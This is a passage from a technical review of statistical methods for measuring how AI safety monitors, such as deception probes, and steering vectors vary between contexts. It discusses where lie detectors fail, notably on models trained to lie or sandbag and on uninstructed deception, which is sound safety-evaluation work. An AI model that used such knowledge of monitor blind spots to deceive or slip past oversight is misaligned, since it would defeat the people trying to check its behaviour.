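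The rank argument behind conformal methods shows that an average of 1/(k + 1) of new contexts fall below the worst of k tested ones. For ten contexts this is 9%, compared with the 26% that ten clean results leave possible. This is an average over all the samples a developer might have drawn, and any particular sample may be a lucky one. Testing 19 contexts brings the average down to 5%, but there is still a 38% chance that more than 5% of contexts are worse than the worst of the 19, and a 14% chance that more than 10% are. Reducing the 38% chance to 5% takes 59 contexts.

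The same rank argument covers several future contexts at once. If a developer has tested k contexts and will use the monitor in n more, the context where the monitor performs worst is equally likely to be any of the k + n. The chance that it is a future one is n/(k + n). Keeping that chance to 5% for 20 new contexts would require testing 380.

Bounds based on ranks tend to be pessimistic. In Hallee's simulations with data from a bell curve, the true 95th percentile was 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of 59 results averaged 2.31 and the fourth largest of 153 averaged 1.99. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) attributes this pessimism to ranks moving in whole steps. For example, a developer with 80 contexts has to use the worst result, as with 59, because using the second-worst requires at least 93. The paper proposes a Bayesian method to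 give tighter limits.

*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof by Herbert Robbins that only ranked results can give tolerance limits that hold for every distribution. Any other method requires an assumption about the distribution.

### Assuming a bell curve

If log-odds follow a bell curve across contexts, a developer can use the mean and standard deviation of all the results to estimate how low the worst few per cent lie. The tolerance bound is

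ȳ − gS

where ȳ is the mean log-odds in the tested contexts and S is their standard deviation. If both were known exactly for the whole population, a g of 1.645 would give the level that 95% of contexts exceed. With k contexts, g has to be larger to allow for errors in both:

g = t / √k

Here t is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√k. Statistical software can calculate t, and there are also printed tables. The one in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives t/√k as 3.707 for six results and 2.911 for ten.

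For the six recalls, the bound is 1.50 − 3.71 × 1.72 = −4.88, which is a recall of 0.8%. A developer could therefore be 95% confident that 95% of contexts have a recall above 0.8%, which is too low to be useful. Making the claim about fewer contexts helps only a little, raising the bound to 2.5% for 90% of contexts and 15% for 75%.

The next table shows what the bound would be if more contexts gave the same mean and standard deviation.

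| Contexts | Factor g | Recall that 95% of contexts exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.71 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.91 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 2.40 | 6.8% |
| 50 | 2.07 | 11% |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 21% |

Testing more contexts could raise the bound to 21% at most, because the monitor's true recall varies so widely between contexts. A consistent monitor requires much less testing. If ten contexts gave a mean log-odds of 2.20 (90% recall) and a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound would be 79%. If the developer used only the ranks of the results, they would need 59 contexts to make any claim about 95% of contexts.

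That saving depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose the monitor has a recall close to 90% in nine contexts out of ten and 20% in the tenth. Ten randomly chosen contexts will include none of the bad ones 35% of the time. The developer would then see ten similar results and calculate a bound of about 79%, even though recall is 20% in a tenth of contexts. The rank-based claim from the same ten results, that at most 26% of contexts are worse than the lowest one tested, would still be true.

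Skewed data cause a similar error. Blatman and colleagues simulated measurements from a skewed distribution with a 5% chance of exceeding a limit, then bounded that chance using a tolerance method that assumes normally distributed data. An upper bound with 95% confidence should fall below the true chance in 5% of samples, but this one did so in 17% of samples with ten measurements and 25% of those with thirty. The error became more frequent with more data because the bound became more precise around the wrong value.

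Converting recall to log-odds may remove some of the skew. But Blatman and colleagues argue against relying on such conversions with small samples, because nobody can check whether the converted data follow a bell curve, especially in the tail. The same problem applies to monitors, since we can learn almost nothing about the shape of the worst 5% from six or ten results.

Assuming less about the shape of the distribution gives a looser bound. Whatever the shape, at least 95% of the distribution lies above the point 4.36 standard deviations below the mean. If the distribution has a single peak, 2.91 standard deviations are enough, compared with 1.645 for a bell curve. For the consistent monitor, with a mean of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 0.3, these distances give recalls of 71%, 79% and 85%. The shape matters less when the spread is small. But these figures treat the mean and standard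 deviation as known, and ten contexts are too few to estimate either precisely.

### Extreme-value methods

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It extrapolates to rarer events from only the most extreme observations, so it can describe a tail without assuming that the whole distribution follows a bell curve.

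Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict the most dangerous query a model would receive in deployment. For each test query they measured the probability q that the model produces a harmful output, which is informative even when every sampled output is harmless. They converted q to a score, ψ = −log(−log q). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall along a straight line:

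log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it. To predict the worst of n queries, they found the score at which the share is 1/n.

The tests used 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

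A developer could apply the method to contexts by scoring how badly the monitor does in each one. Suppose one context in 100 has recall below 50%, and the fitted line lowers log-odds by 1 for each further factor of ten. One context in 1,000 would then have recall below 27%, and one in 10,000 would have recall below 12%. Unlike a count of failures, this estimates how bad rare failures might be, but it requires many contexts. With only ten, the ten most extreme results are the whole sample, so the line would describe ordinary contexts instead of the tail. The method is more practical within one context, where a developer may have thousands of cases and want to know how low the monitor's score could fall on a rare one.

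The extrapolation also fails if the test set lacks a rare type of input. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

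They also built an artificial case in which 0.32% of prompts were attacks optimised to extract a password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. They argue that no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can work if scores on those inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. They therefore fine-tuned the model itself so that its worst failures would lie closer to the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They did not try this fine-tuning on monitors.

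A test of such forecasts can be too easy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that at least one of n unseen queries exceeds a risk threshold. It uses 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, split at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. If the split was by paraphrase, almost every request appeared in both sets, so the result is evidence about new wordings but provides little evidence about new requests.

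### How precisely the spread can be known

The tolerance bound and the prediction interval both depend on an estimate of τ, which is very rough when there are few contexts. The table extends the chi-squared calculation for the six recalls to other numbers of contexts. It shows which values of τ are compatible with an estimate of 1.0, and the last column shows what these values of τ would mean for a monitor whose median recall is exactly 80%.

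| Contexts | 95% interval for τ | Recall that 95% of contexts exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 60% to 3% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 56% to 17% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 53% to 27% |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 50% to 34% |

With five contexts, a developer cannot distinguish a monitor that catches most bad cases nearly everywhere from one that is almost useless in some contexts. With ten, the upper end of the interval for τ is still 2.7 times the lower end. Estimating τ to within roughly 20% takes about 50 contexts, and halving that error would take about 200. Hallee calculates that the standard deviation of a reactor simulation's results is accurate to about 3% after 1,200 runs, which very few monitor tests could match.

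These intervals may still be too narrow, because the chi-squared formula understates the uncertainty when very good or very bad results are more common than in a normal distribution. One such result can dominate S, as InjecAgent does among the six recalls. Comparing two monitors' values of τ is even less reliable, because both estimates have errors of this size. If one monitor has an estimated τ of 0.7 and another 1.2, each from ten separate contexts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

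### More contexts or more cases

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more contexts and labelling more cases in each. If there are k contexts with n bad cases each, the variance of the average recall is

τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

Here τ is on the recall scale, and σ² is the variance of a single case's result (caught or missed) within a context. As before, adding cases reduces only the second term.

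Suppose each new context costs C to build and check, and each case costs c to label. The total cost is k(C + nc). Multiplying this by the variance removes k and leaves

(τ² + σ²/n)(C + nc)

This is smallest when

n = (σ/τ) × √(C/c)

The budget determines how many contexts the developer can test, but not the best number of cases per context. Adding cases to each context is worthwhile when a case uses little of the budget compared with a new context, or when the monitor varies little between contexts.

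For example, a monitor might have an average recall of 80% and a τ of 10 percentage points. σ² is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1², or 0.15, so σ is 0.39. If a context costs $2,000 and a labelled case costs $5, the best n is 3.9 × 20, or about 77. The table compares three ways to spend about $50,000.

| Contexts | Bad cases in each | Standard error of average recall | Share of bad contexts still possible if none fails |
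|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 | 4.5 points | 45% |
| 21 | 75 | 2.4 points | 13% |
| 24 | 16 | 2.8 points | 12% |

The first option involves 8,000 labelled cases, five times as many as the second, yet it gives the least information about new contexts. The third has the most contexts but is also a poor choice, because with only 16 cases in each, noise would increase the standard deviation of the measured recalls from 10 points to about 14, making the monitor look less consistent than it is. A developer can subtract the noise when estimating τ, but would still often misjudge whether an individual context is above the floor.

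Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of ordinary benchmark scores in the same way. He treats questions, sampled from a larger population, as the contexts and repeated answers to a question as the cases within a context. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. He also shows that ignoring groups of related questions can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points when he allowed for questions sharing a passage and 0.44 when he did not.

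### Why low false-positive rates need many harmless cases

A few dozen bad cases per context may be enough to measure recall, but measuring a false-positive rate of 1% takes far more harmless cases. With 100 harmless cases and a true rate of 1%, a developer has a 37% chance of seeing no false positives. The zero-failure rule applies here too, with cases in place of contexts. A developer needs 299 harmless cases without a false positive to show with 95% confidence that the rate in that context is below 1%.

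A monitor well within the limit would often fail this test too. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 299 cases. With 2,000 cases, a developer can allow up to 12 false alarms with the same confidence, and this monitor then passes about four times in five.

Harmless cases are often cheap because most logged traffic is harmless. Suppose a context still costs $2,000, a harmless case costs one cent, and false-positive rates average 1% with a τ of one percentage point. The formula for the best n then gives about 4,400 harmless cases per context. The number is high because σ is about ten times τ and each case costs almost nothing.

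Thousands of harmless cases give a precise false-positive rate only for the contexts they come from. To limit false alarms in a new context, the developer again needs many contexts. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) addresses the closely related problem of predicting a measurement on a new patient from repeated measurements on earlier patients. One of its methods draws a single observation at random from each group. For a monitor, the developer would draw one harmless case at random from each of k contexts and set the threshold at the highest of their scores. By the same rank argument as before, a harmless case from a new context has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold. Limiting the false-positive rate to 1% would therefore take 99 contexts, however many cases each contains.

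Using one case per context leaves most of the data unused. Dunn and colleagues also repeat the draw many times and combine the results, which makes the answer more stable. This doubles the guaranteed error rate, although in practice the actual rate stays close to the intended one. Another of their methods averages the distributions from all the groups. It works with any number of groups, but its accuracy is guaranteed only as that number becomes very large. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends these methods to a new group with a few observations already available, for example when an operator has collected some harmless traffic before switching the monitor on.

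The 1% in these guarantees is an average over new contexts. A monitor could meet it by raising no false alarms in 98 contexts out of 100 and flagging half the harmless cases in the other two.

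## Measuring how steering varies between contexts

To test a probe, a developer compares its scores with labels. A steering vector changes the model's behaviour, so the developer has to run the model with and without the vector and measure the difference. A probe that fails in some context usually just misses bad cases, but a vector meant to make a model more honest can make it less honest. If steering has the intended effect on most inputs and the opposite effect on the rest, the average effect can still be positive, and a developer who looks only at the average won't notice the harm.

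### Steerability as a slope

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how steering varies between contexts. It used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which matches the target behaviour. A language model gives every possible next token a logit, a number that is higher for more likely tokens. The behaviour score is the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other, which equals the log-odds of choosing the matching answer over the other.

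Tan and colleagues measured this score at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of the line steerability. Suppose the scores for one question, from the lowest strength to the highest, are −2.0, −1.4, −0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1. Because the strengths are symmetrical around zero, the slope is

Σ(strength × score) / Σ(strength²) = 9.8 / 7 = 1.4

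Each extra unit of strength therefore multiplies the odds of the matching answer by e^1.4, or about 4. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

A dataset's steerability is the average slope across its questions. If 60% of questions have a slope of 1.4 and 40% have a slope of −0.6, the dataset's steerability is 0.6. A vector that produced a slope of 0.6 on every question would give the same result.

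Slopes have no upper or lower limit, so a developer can analyse them without converting them to log-odds. But they depend on the length of the vector, because doubling the length has the same effect as doubling every strength. Tan and colleagues therefore rescaled vectors built from different prompts to the same length before comparing them.

### Reversed effects

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, nearly all from a collection in which a language model wrote questions about a model's personality, opinions and risky tendencies, such as seeking power. For each dataset, they built one vector for Llama-2-7B-Chat and one for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, then tested each vector on other questions from the same dataset. Even under these favourable conditions, steering had the opposite effect on some questions in every dataset, and on almost half the questions in several. In one dataset, about preferring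 small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones, the slopes formed two clusters instead of one.

The answer format explains part of this variation. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the matching answer was A or B, so a vector could not simply push towards one letter. Even so, models were easier to steer towards the matching answer when it had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, steering towards "Yes" was generally easier.

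Steering can have a reversed effect on some questions if it also favours one answer letter. Suppose it raises the score by 0.3 per unit of strength through the behaviour, and favouring B adds another 0.9 when the matching answer is B but subtracts 0.9 when it is A. The slope is then 1.2 for B and −0.6 for A. Randomising the letters gives an average slope of 0.3, which is correct for the behaviour, but the effect is still reversed on half of the questions. Free text has no answer letters, so it might not have this kind of reversal. However, letters and yes-or-no wording left much of the variation unexplained in many datasets.

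Tan and colleagues also changed the prompt. For example, they built a vector with an ordinary system prompt and applied it after telling the model "You believe you are being watched by humans." If steering worked well on a dataset before such a change, it tended to work well afterwards too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steerability was lower on average after the change, especially for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat worse the more the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour. This is a problem because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

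### Predicting which datasets steer reliably

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether the type of training prompt affects how reliable the vectors are, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets from the same collection. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples to bring out the behaviour. Every type had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

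*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted online in 2026, extends this work. Depending on which of the seven prompt types was used, between 29% and 43% of effects were reversed. The range was 9.5% to 22.5% in the six most steerable datasets. In the six least steerable, about half of the effects were reversed, and the average effect was negative with some prompt types.

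The seven vectors for a dataset often pointed in quite different directions, but the same datasets were mostly easy to steer whichever vector was used, with many correlations above 0.8. The individual questions that were easy to steer varied much more from vector to vector, and a few of those correlations were negative. A list of the inputs on which one vector backfires may therefore not help much with another vector for the same behaviour.

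Two geometric measures predicted which datasets would produce reliable steering vectors. The first is how closely the activation differences for individual pairs of training examples align with their average, the steering vector. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. When the differences point in many directions, they largely cancel out and the steering vector is short. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets (an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.5) and more than four times as long in the least steerable (less than 0.25).

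The second measure, d′, is the distance between the average activations of the two classes along the steering direction, divided by their typical standard deviation. In the earlier bell-curve example of a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, d′ was 2.33. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer reversals.

A developer can calculate both measures from training activations before steering, so they are good candidate predictors in a regression across contexts. The evidence so far comes from one model and one style of question, and Braun notes that it is correlational and does not establish a cause.

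### Spread within a context and between contexts

The share of reversed effects within a dataset and the differences between datasets are separate kinds of variation. The earlier two-level model can keep them apart if it has a term for each input:

s_ij = μ + u_j + w_ij

Here s_ij is the slope for input i in context j, while μ, u_j and τ are defined as before but now apply to each context's average slope. The term w_ij is the difference between an input's slope and its context's average, and has standard deviation ω. Testing more inputs gives a more precise estimate of the context's average but does not reduce ω, so it does not lower the share of inputs on which steering backfires.

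Suppose a developer tests a vector in ten contexts with 500 inputs in each. The average slope is 0.8, the contexts' averages have a standard deviation of 0.7, and ω is 1.5. The noise in each context's average is 1.5/√500, or about 0.07, so τ is also about 0.7. The confidence interval for the mean is 0.30 to 1.30, so the developer would usually report that steering works. But the prediction interval for the average slope in a new context is −0.86 to 2.46, with a 15% chance of a zero or negative slope. If a slope below 0.2 is too small to be useful, the chance of a useless or harmful result is 22%.

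Steering can backfire on many inputs even in a context where its average effect is positive. If slopes within a context follow a bell curve, 30% of them are negative in a context whose mean slope equals the average across contexts, 0.8. The share is 16% in a context one τ above that average and 47% in a context one τ below it. A developer who has the slope for each input should count the negative ones directly, because slopes don't always follow a bell curve. In the dataset about immediate rewards, for example, they form two clusters.

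For each context, a useful report would therefore give the average slope, the share of inputs with a reversed effect, and ω. Across contexts, it would give μ, τ, the prediction interval, and the chance that a new context's average slope falls below the smallest useful effect. The developer can also count the contexts with a negative average slope and apply the counting rules used for a probe's recall.

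Published tests rarely include enough independent contexts to measure how steering varies between them. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built steering vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from questions about either politics or language-technology research, then tested them on the other subject. Steering shifted sycophancy in the intended direction in 14 of 16 conditions. Among the nine conditions where steering had clearly worked on the original subject, the median effect on the new subject was 46.5% as large. But the 16 conditions share two subjects and four models, so they amount to far fewer than 16 independent contexts.

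### Steering in open-ended text

A developer can read exact logits from multiple-choice questions, but for free text they have to sample answers and have a person or another model score them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 16 prompts in each of six contexts, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, they sampled four answers at each of five steering strengths, and a judge model scored the answers, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a slope for each prompt.

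A vector passed the test if it significantly moved its target behaviour in the intended direction in at least one context and never significantly moved it in the opposite direction. Vectors for 52 behaviours passed on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen, so between 22% and 30% failed. Some of the vectors that failed may have real effects that were too small to detect. Passing is also weak evidence that a vector will work in new contexts, because it had to work in only one of the six tested.

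Their results show why it is important to remove noise before estimating τ. For Gemma-3-4B, they split the prompts into two halves and checked whether a vector's effects on other behaviours varied between contexts in the same way in both halves. After they subtracted each effect's average over contexts, the correlation between the halves was 0.28. A standard correction for using all the prompts instead of half raises this to about 0.44, which suggests that more than half of the apparent variance between contexts was noise.

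Raj compared multiple-choice results with free text for three behaviours, using 24 prompts for each behaviour on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strengths had already worked on multiple-choice questions. A judge model, which was not told whether the answers were steered, scored them from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | Not steered | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
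| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering in either direction increased hallucination (making things up). A single slope would hide these failures. If the positive and negative strengths were equal in size, the slope would be positive for refusal and zero for hallucination. A developer should therefore also report the score at each strength, particularly the one they plan to use.

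### Side effects on other abilities

A vector can have the intended effect and still damage the model in other ways. To limit the damage, Raj chose the strongest setting that kept drops in score on three standard benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested that setting on new questions. With a limit of three percentage points, 40 of 55 settings still had their intended effect and stayed within the limit. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems not used to choose the settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. The drop was statistically clear for only 14 of 56 settings, partly because each test had just 64 problems.

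Side effects can also vary between contexts when the intended effect does not. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* With the standard difference-of-averages vector on Gemma-2-2B, the gain in the target concept was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in the other languages. But the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages, and the loss of relevance to the user's request rose from 0.27 to 0.61. A developer who checked only the target concept would miss these larger side effects.

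Yang and colleagues also compared steering with prompting the model to express the concept. Across 23 methods and two Gemma-2 models, any activation-steering method that had a stronger effect than their main prompting method also caused more side effects overall. A test of a steering vector should include a prompt as a baseline in every context, since the prompt may have the same effect with fewer side effects.

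Which abilities steering harms depends on the behaviour being steered. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method largely preserved the abilities of Llama-3.3-70B when steering for compassion, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 points when steering for honesty. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. These effects weren't always mutual. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

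A developer can't test every ability, but can estimate a separate mean, τ and prediction interval for each ability that matters in the planned use. For a side effect, the useful figure is the chance that the loss in a new context will exceed what the developer can accept.

### Is steerability a property of the dataset?

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is "mostly a property of the dataset" because largely the same datasets were easy to steer in both models. If that is right, a developer could test a vector's behaviour on one model and expect similar results on the next. The rank correlation between the models was 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.59 with changed prompts, so one model's ranking accounts for about 59% of the variance in the other's in the first case but only 34% in the second. The correlations were lower, at 0.47 and 0.49, when datasets were ranked by how much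 steering varied between questions.

A correlation also can't detect a difference that affects every dataset equally. Steerability can be split into four parts:

steerability = overall mean + dataset effect + model effect + interaction

The interaction is the part of steerability specific to one dataset on one model. The correlation between models mainly depends on how large the dataset effect is relative to the interaction, and it omits the model effect. For example, if three datasets have steerabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on one model and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on another, the correlation is perfect even though steering is ten times weaker on the second model.

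Later work provides evidence that steering effects depend on both the dataset and the model. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested 24 simple concepts, such as which continent a place is in. Billa applied each model's output layer to its intermediate activations and measured how often the correct answer already ranked first. Measurements on Gemma-2-2B predicted steering effects on Qwen-7B and Llama-8B with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, almost as well as measurements on those models themselves. But in the Pythia model family, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 in the largest, and the average effect more than tripled.

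*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences between models. It tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. Two of the methods add vectors to activations, but they aim to improve performance on tasks, so the results may not apply to vectors for traits such as honesty. The results are still a good reason to test steering again on each new model.

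Tan and colleagues' main comparison covers only two models, far too few to estimate how much steerability varies between models. With two results, and assuming a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. They also report high correlations for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, which strengthens the case for a dataset effect, but four models is a small sample. The more recent tests by Raj, Ong and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues use models with at most 12 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models in use today.

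Each behaviour has only one dataset, so a low steerability could come from either the behaviour or the way the questions present it. Separating the two would require several datasets for each behaviour, preferably by different authors, tested on several models. The datasets also share a source, which makes them less informative about questions from elsewhere. If the shared source gives their steerabilities a correlation of 0.2, 40 datasets are about as informative as 4.5 independent ones.

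Tan and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because free text is hard to score objectively and earlier studies had found that results from the two formats generally agree. Raj's results for refusal and hallucination show that the formats can disagree even on the direction of an effect. A few clear examples from machine-written multiple-choice questions are enough to prove that steering can backfire frequently even when its average effect is positive, but estimating how often it will backfire in a customer-service assistant requires tests on that assistant's own model, prompts and free-text answers.

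## What to do when the spread is wide

A developer who finds that a monitor's performance varies widely between contexts can look for features that explain the variation, narrow the claim to contexts where performance is more even, or rebuild the monitor. All three risk overfitting, because someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find an explanation, a boundary or a design that fits only the contexts tested.

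### Explaining the spread

A regression across contexts, or meta-regression, adds known features of the contexts to the two-level model. With one feature, the model is

y_j = β₀ + β₁x_j + u_j + e_j

For example, x_j could be 1 if context j involves software tools and 0 otherwise. Then β₀ is the average performance without tools, β₁ is the difference that tools make, and τ measures only the remaining variation. To predict performance in a new context, the developer enters its value of x and calculates the interval around β₀ + β₁x.

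Accounting for one feature often leaves most of the spread unexplained. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on prompted lies by 31 subject models. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71. A feature with an ordinary correlation of r leaves √(1 − r²) of the standard deviation unexplained. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, a feature with correlations in this range would reduce the standard deviation of 0.07 for the older type of probe only to between 0.05 and 0.064.

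With few contexts, adding features soon does more harm than good. The table assumes ten contexts and features that are pure noise. The second column is the average share of variance in the results that the features appear to explain, and the third is the multiplier for a 95% prediction interval.

| Features | Variance "explained" by chance | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.26 |
| 1 | 11% | 2.31 |
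| 3 | 33% | 2.45 |
| 5 | 56% | 2.78 |
| 8 | 89% | 12.7 |

Nine features would fit ten results perfectly but be useless for predicting a new one. Three irrelevant features would make the interval for a new context about a third wider on average, because the developer has to estimate three more coefficients. Three features would have to explain nearly half of τ² to keep the interval from widening. Comparing the estimates of τ² with and without the features corrects for chance on average, but with three features and ten contexts, the true remaining τ could be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.2 times its estimate.

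Testing features one at a time does not avoid the problem. With ten contexts, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so a developer would miss a real correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time. A developer who tries 20 unrelated features has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant. A common rule of thumb in meta-analysis is to have at least ten studies for each feature. For a typical monitor test, that means choosing one feature before looking at the results.

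### Prompted and trained lies

A good choice for that one feature would be whether the model was prompted or trained to lie. Three of Cooney and colleagues' detectors do not read the model's reasoning: the older probe, a probe that reads activations after a follow-up question, and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to such questions. On prompted lies, their median balanced accuracies were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 models the researchers trained to lie, the medians fell to 0.52 for the older probe, 0.65 for the follow-up probe and 0.50, the same as guessing, for the classifier. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, still scored 0.82, though the method of verifying the models' beliefs favoured it.

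The drop cannot be due to capability, because the figures for prompted lies come from the same base models that the researchers then trained to lie. But the subject of the lies also changed, from trivia to the models' own behaviour, so a regression could not separate its effect from that of training. The 13 models also share two base models and a few types of hidden behaviour, so they count as fewer than 13 independent contexts.

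This feature alone could produce a wide spread. If half the contexts had an accuracy of 0.85 and half had 0.52, the standard deviation would be 0.17 even if nothing else varied. A developer who tested only prompted lies would see none of this variation and could not estimate the effect of training from their results.

### Predicting where a probe will transfer

Some researchers look for predictors in the activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, each on one kind of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts or facts about fictional worlds, and tested them on other kinds. The probes transferred well between these kinds but failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

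The researchers then compared the probes' directions. If w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on datasets A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, their measure of similarity is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Across pairs of datasets, the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one dataset did on the other. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56%. It weights all 8,192 dimensions of the activations equally, although the data vary substantially along fewer than 100 of them.

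The measure is more useful for explaining failures than for forecasting them. To calculate it for a new context, a developer needs labelled cases from that context to train a probe, and could use the same cases to measure the existing monitor's AUROC directly. The similarities can also change when a developer retrains the model. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version.

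The way a researcher elicits deception is a simpler predictor, since a developer can know it without labels. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios that told it to deceive and in scenarios that only gave it an incentive to. A probe trained on uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.89 on uninstructed deception. But uninstructed deception was harder to detect in general, and even a probe trained on it scored only 0.93. Probes transferred almost equally well in both directions, keeping 98% and 96% of the accuracy of probes trained in the target setting. Tests on instructed deception may therefore make a monitor look better than it would be in deployment, where deception is usually uninstructed.

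### Narrowing the claim

When no feature explains enough of the spread, a developer can make a smaller claim. Natarajan and colleagues recommend this for deception probes. Their baseline probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 on ten datasets, with a mean of 0.689 and a standard deviation of 0.165. If we treat the datasets as independent and AUROC as roughly normal, there is a 15% chance that the probe would do worse than guessing on an eleventh. (The 70.6% of variance that they attribute to training instructions is variance among probe designs, not among these datasets.)

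The activations seem to contain the information needed to detect deception. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Those tests used random splits, so the probes may have learned to recognize each dataset's style as well as deception.

Natarajan and colleagues first looked for a single better probe. The one that did best on 50 examples from each of three of the datasets raised the mean AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. They then chose the best probe for each dataset from a set of 23, which raised the mean by 0.108 over the same baseline, to 0.797. Most of the 23 were trained on instructions about a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

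The second gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each probe using results from the same dataset on which they report its performance. If the 23 probes' AUROCs on a dataset varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 for reasons unrelated to the type of deception, the best probe would still score about 0.10 above their average. Some matches are plausible. A probe for dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on a dataset of lies told under pressure, and probes for concealment did well on sandbagging. In a separate test where the researchers knew the type in advance, matched probes often beat the baseline. That is better evidence that matching works, but the test examples were machine-written.

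A company that doesn't know which type of deception to expect might run all the specialised probes at once, but their false alarms add up. If 16 probes each flag 1% of harmless cases independently, together they flag about 15%. Keeping the total at 1% would require cutting each probe's false-positive rate to about 0.06%, which would lower recall. Specialised probes are therefore most useful to a company that has one or two specific threats in mind.

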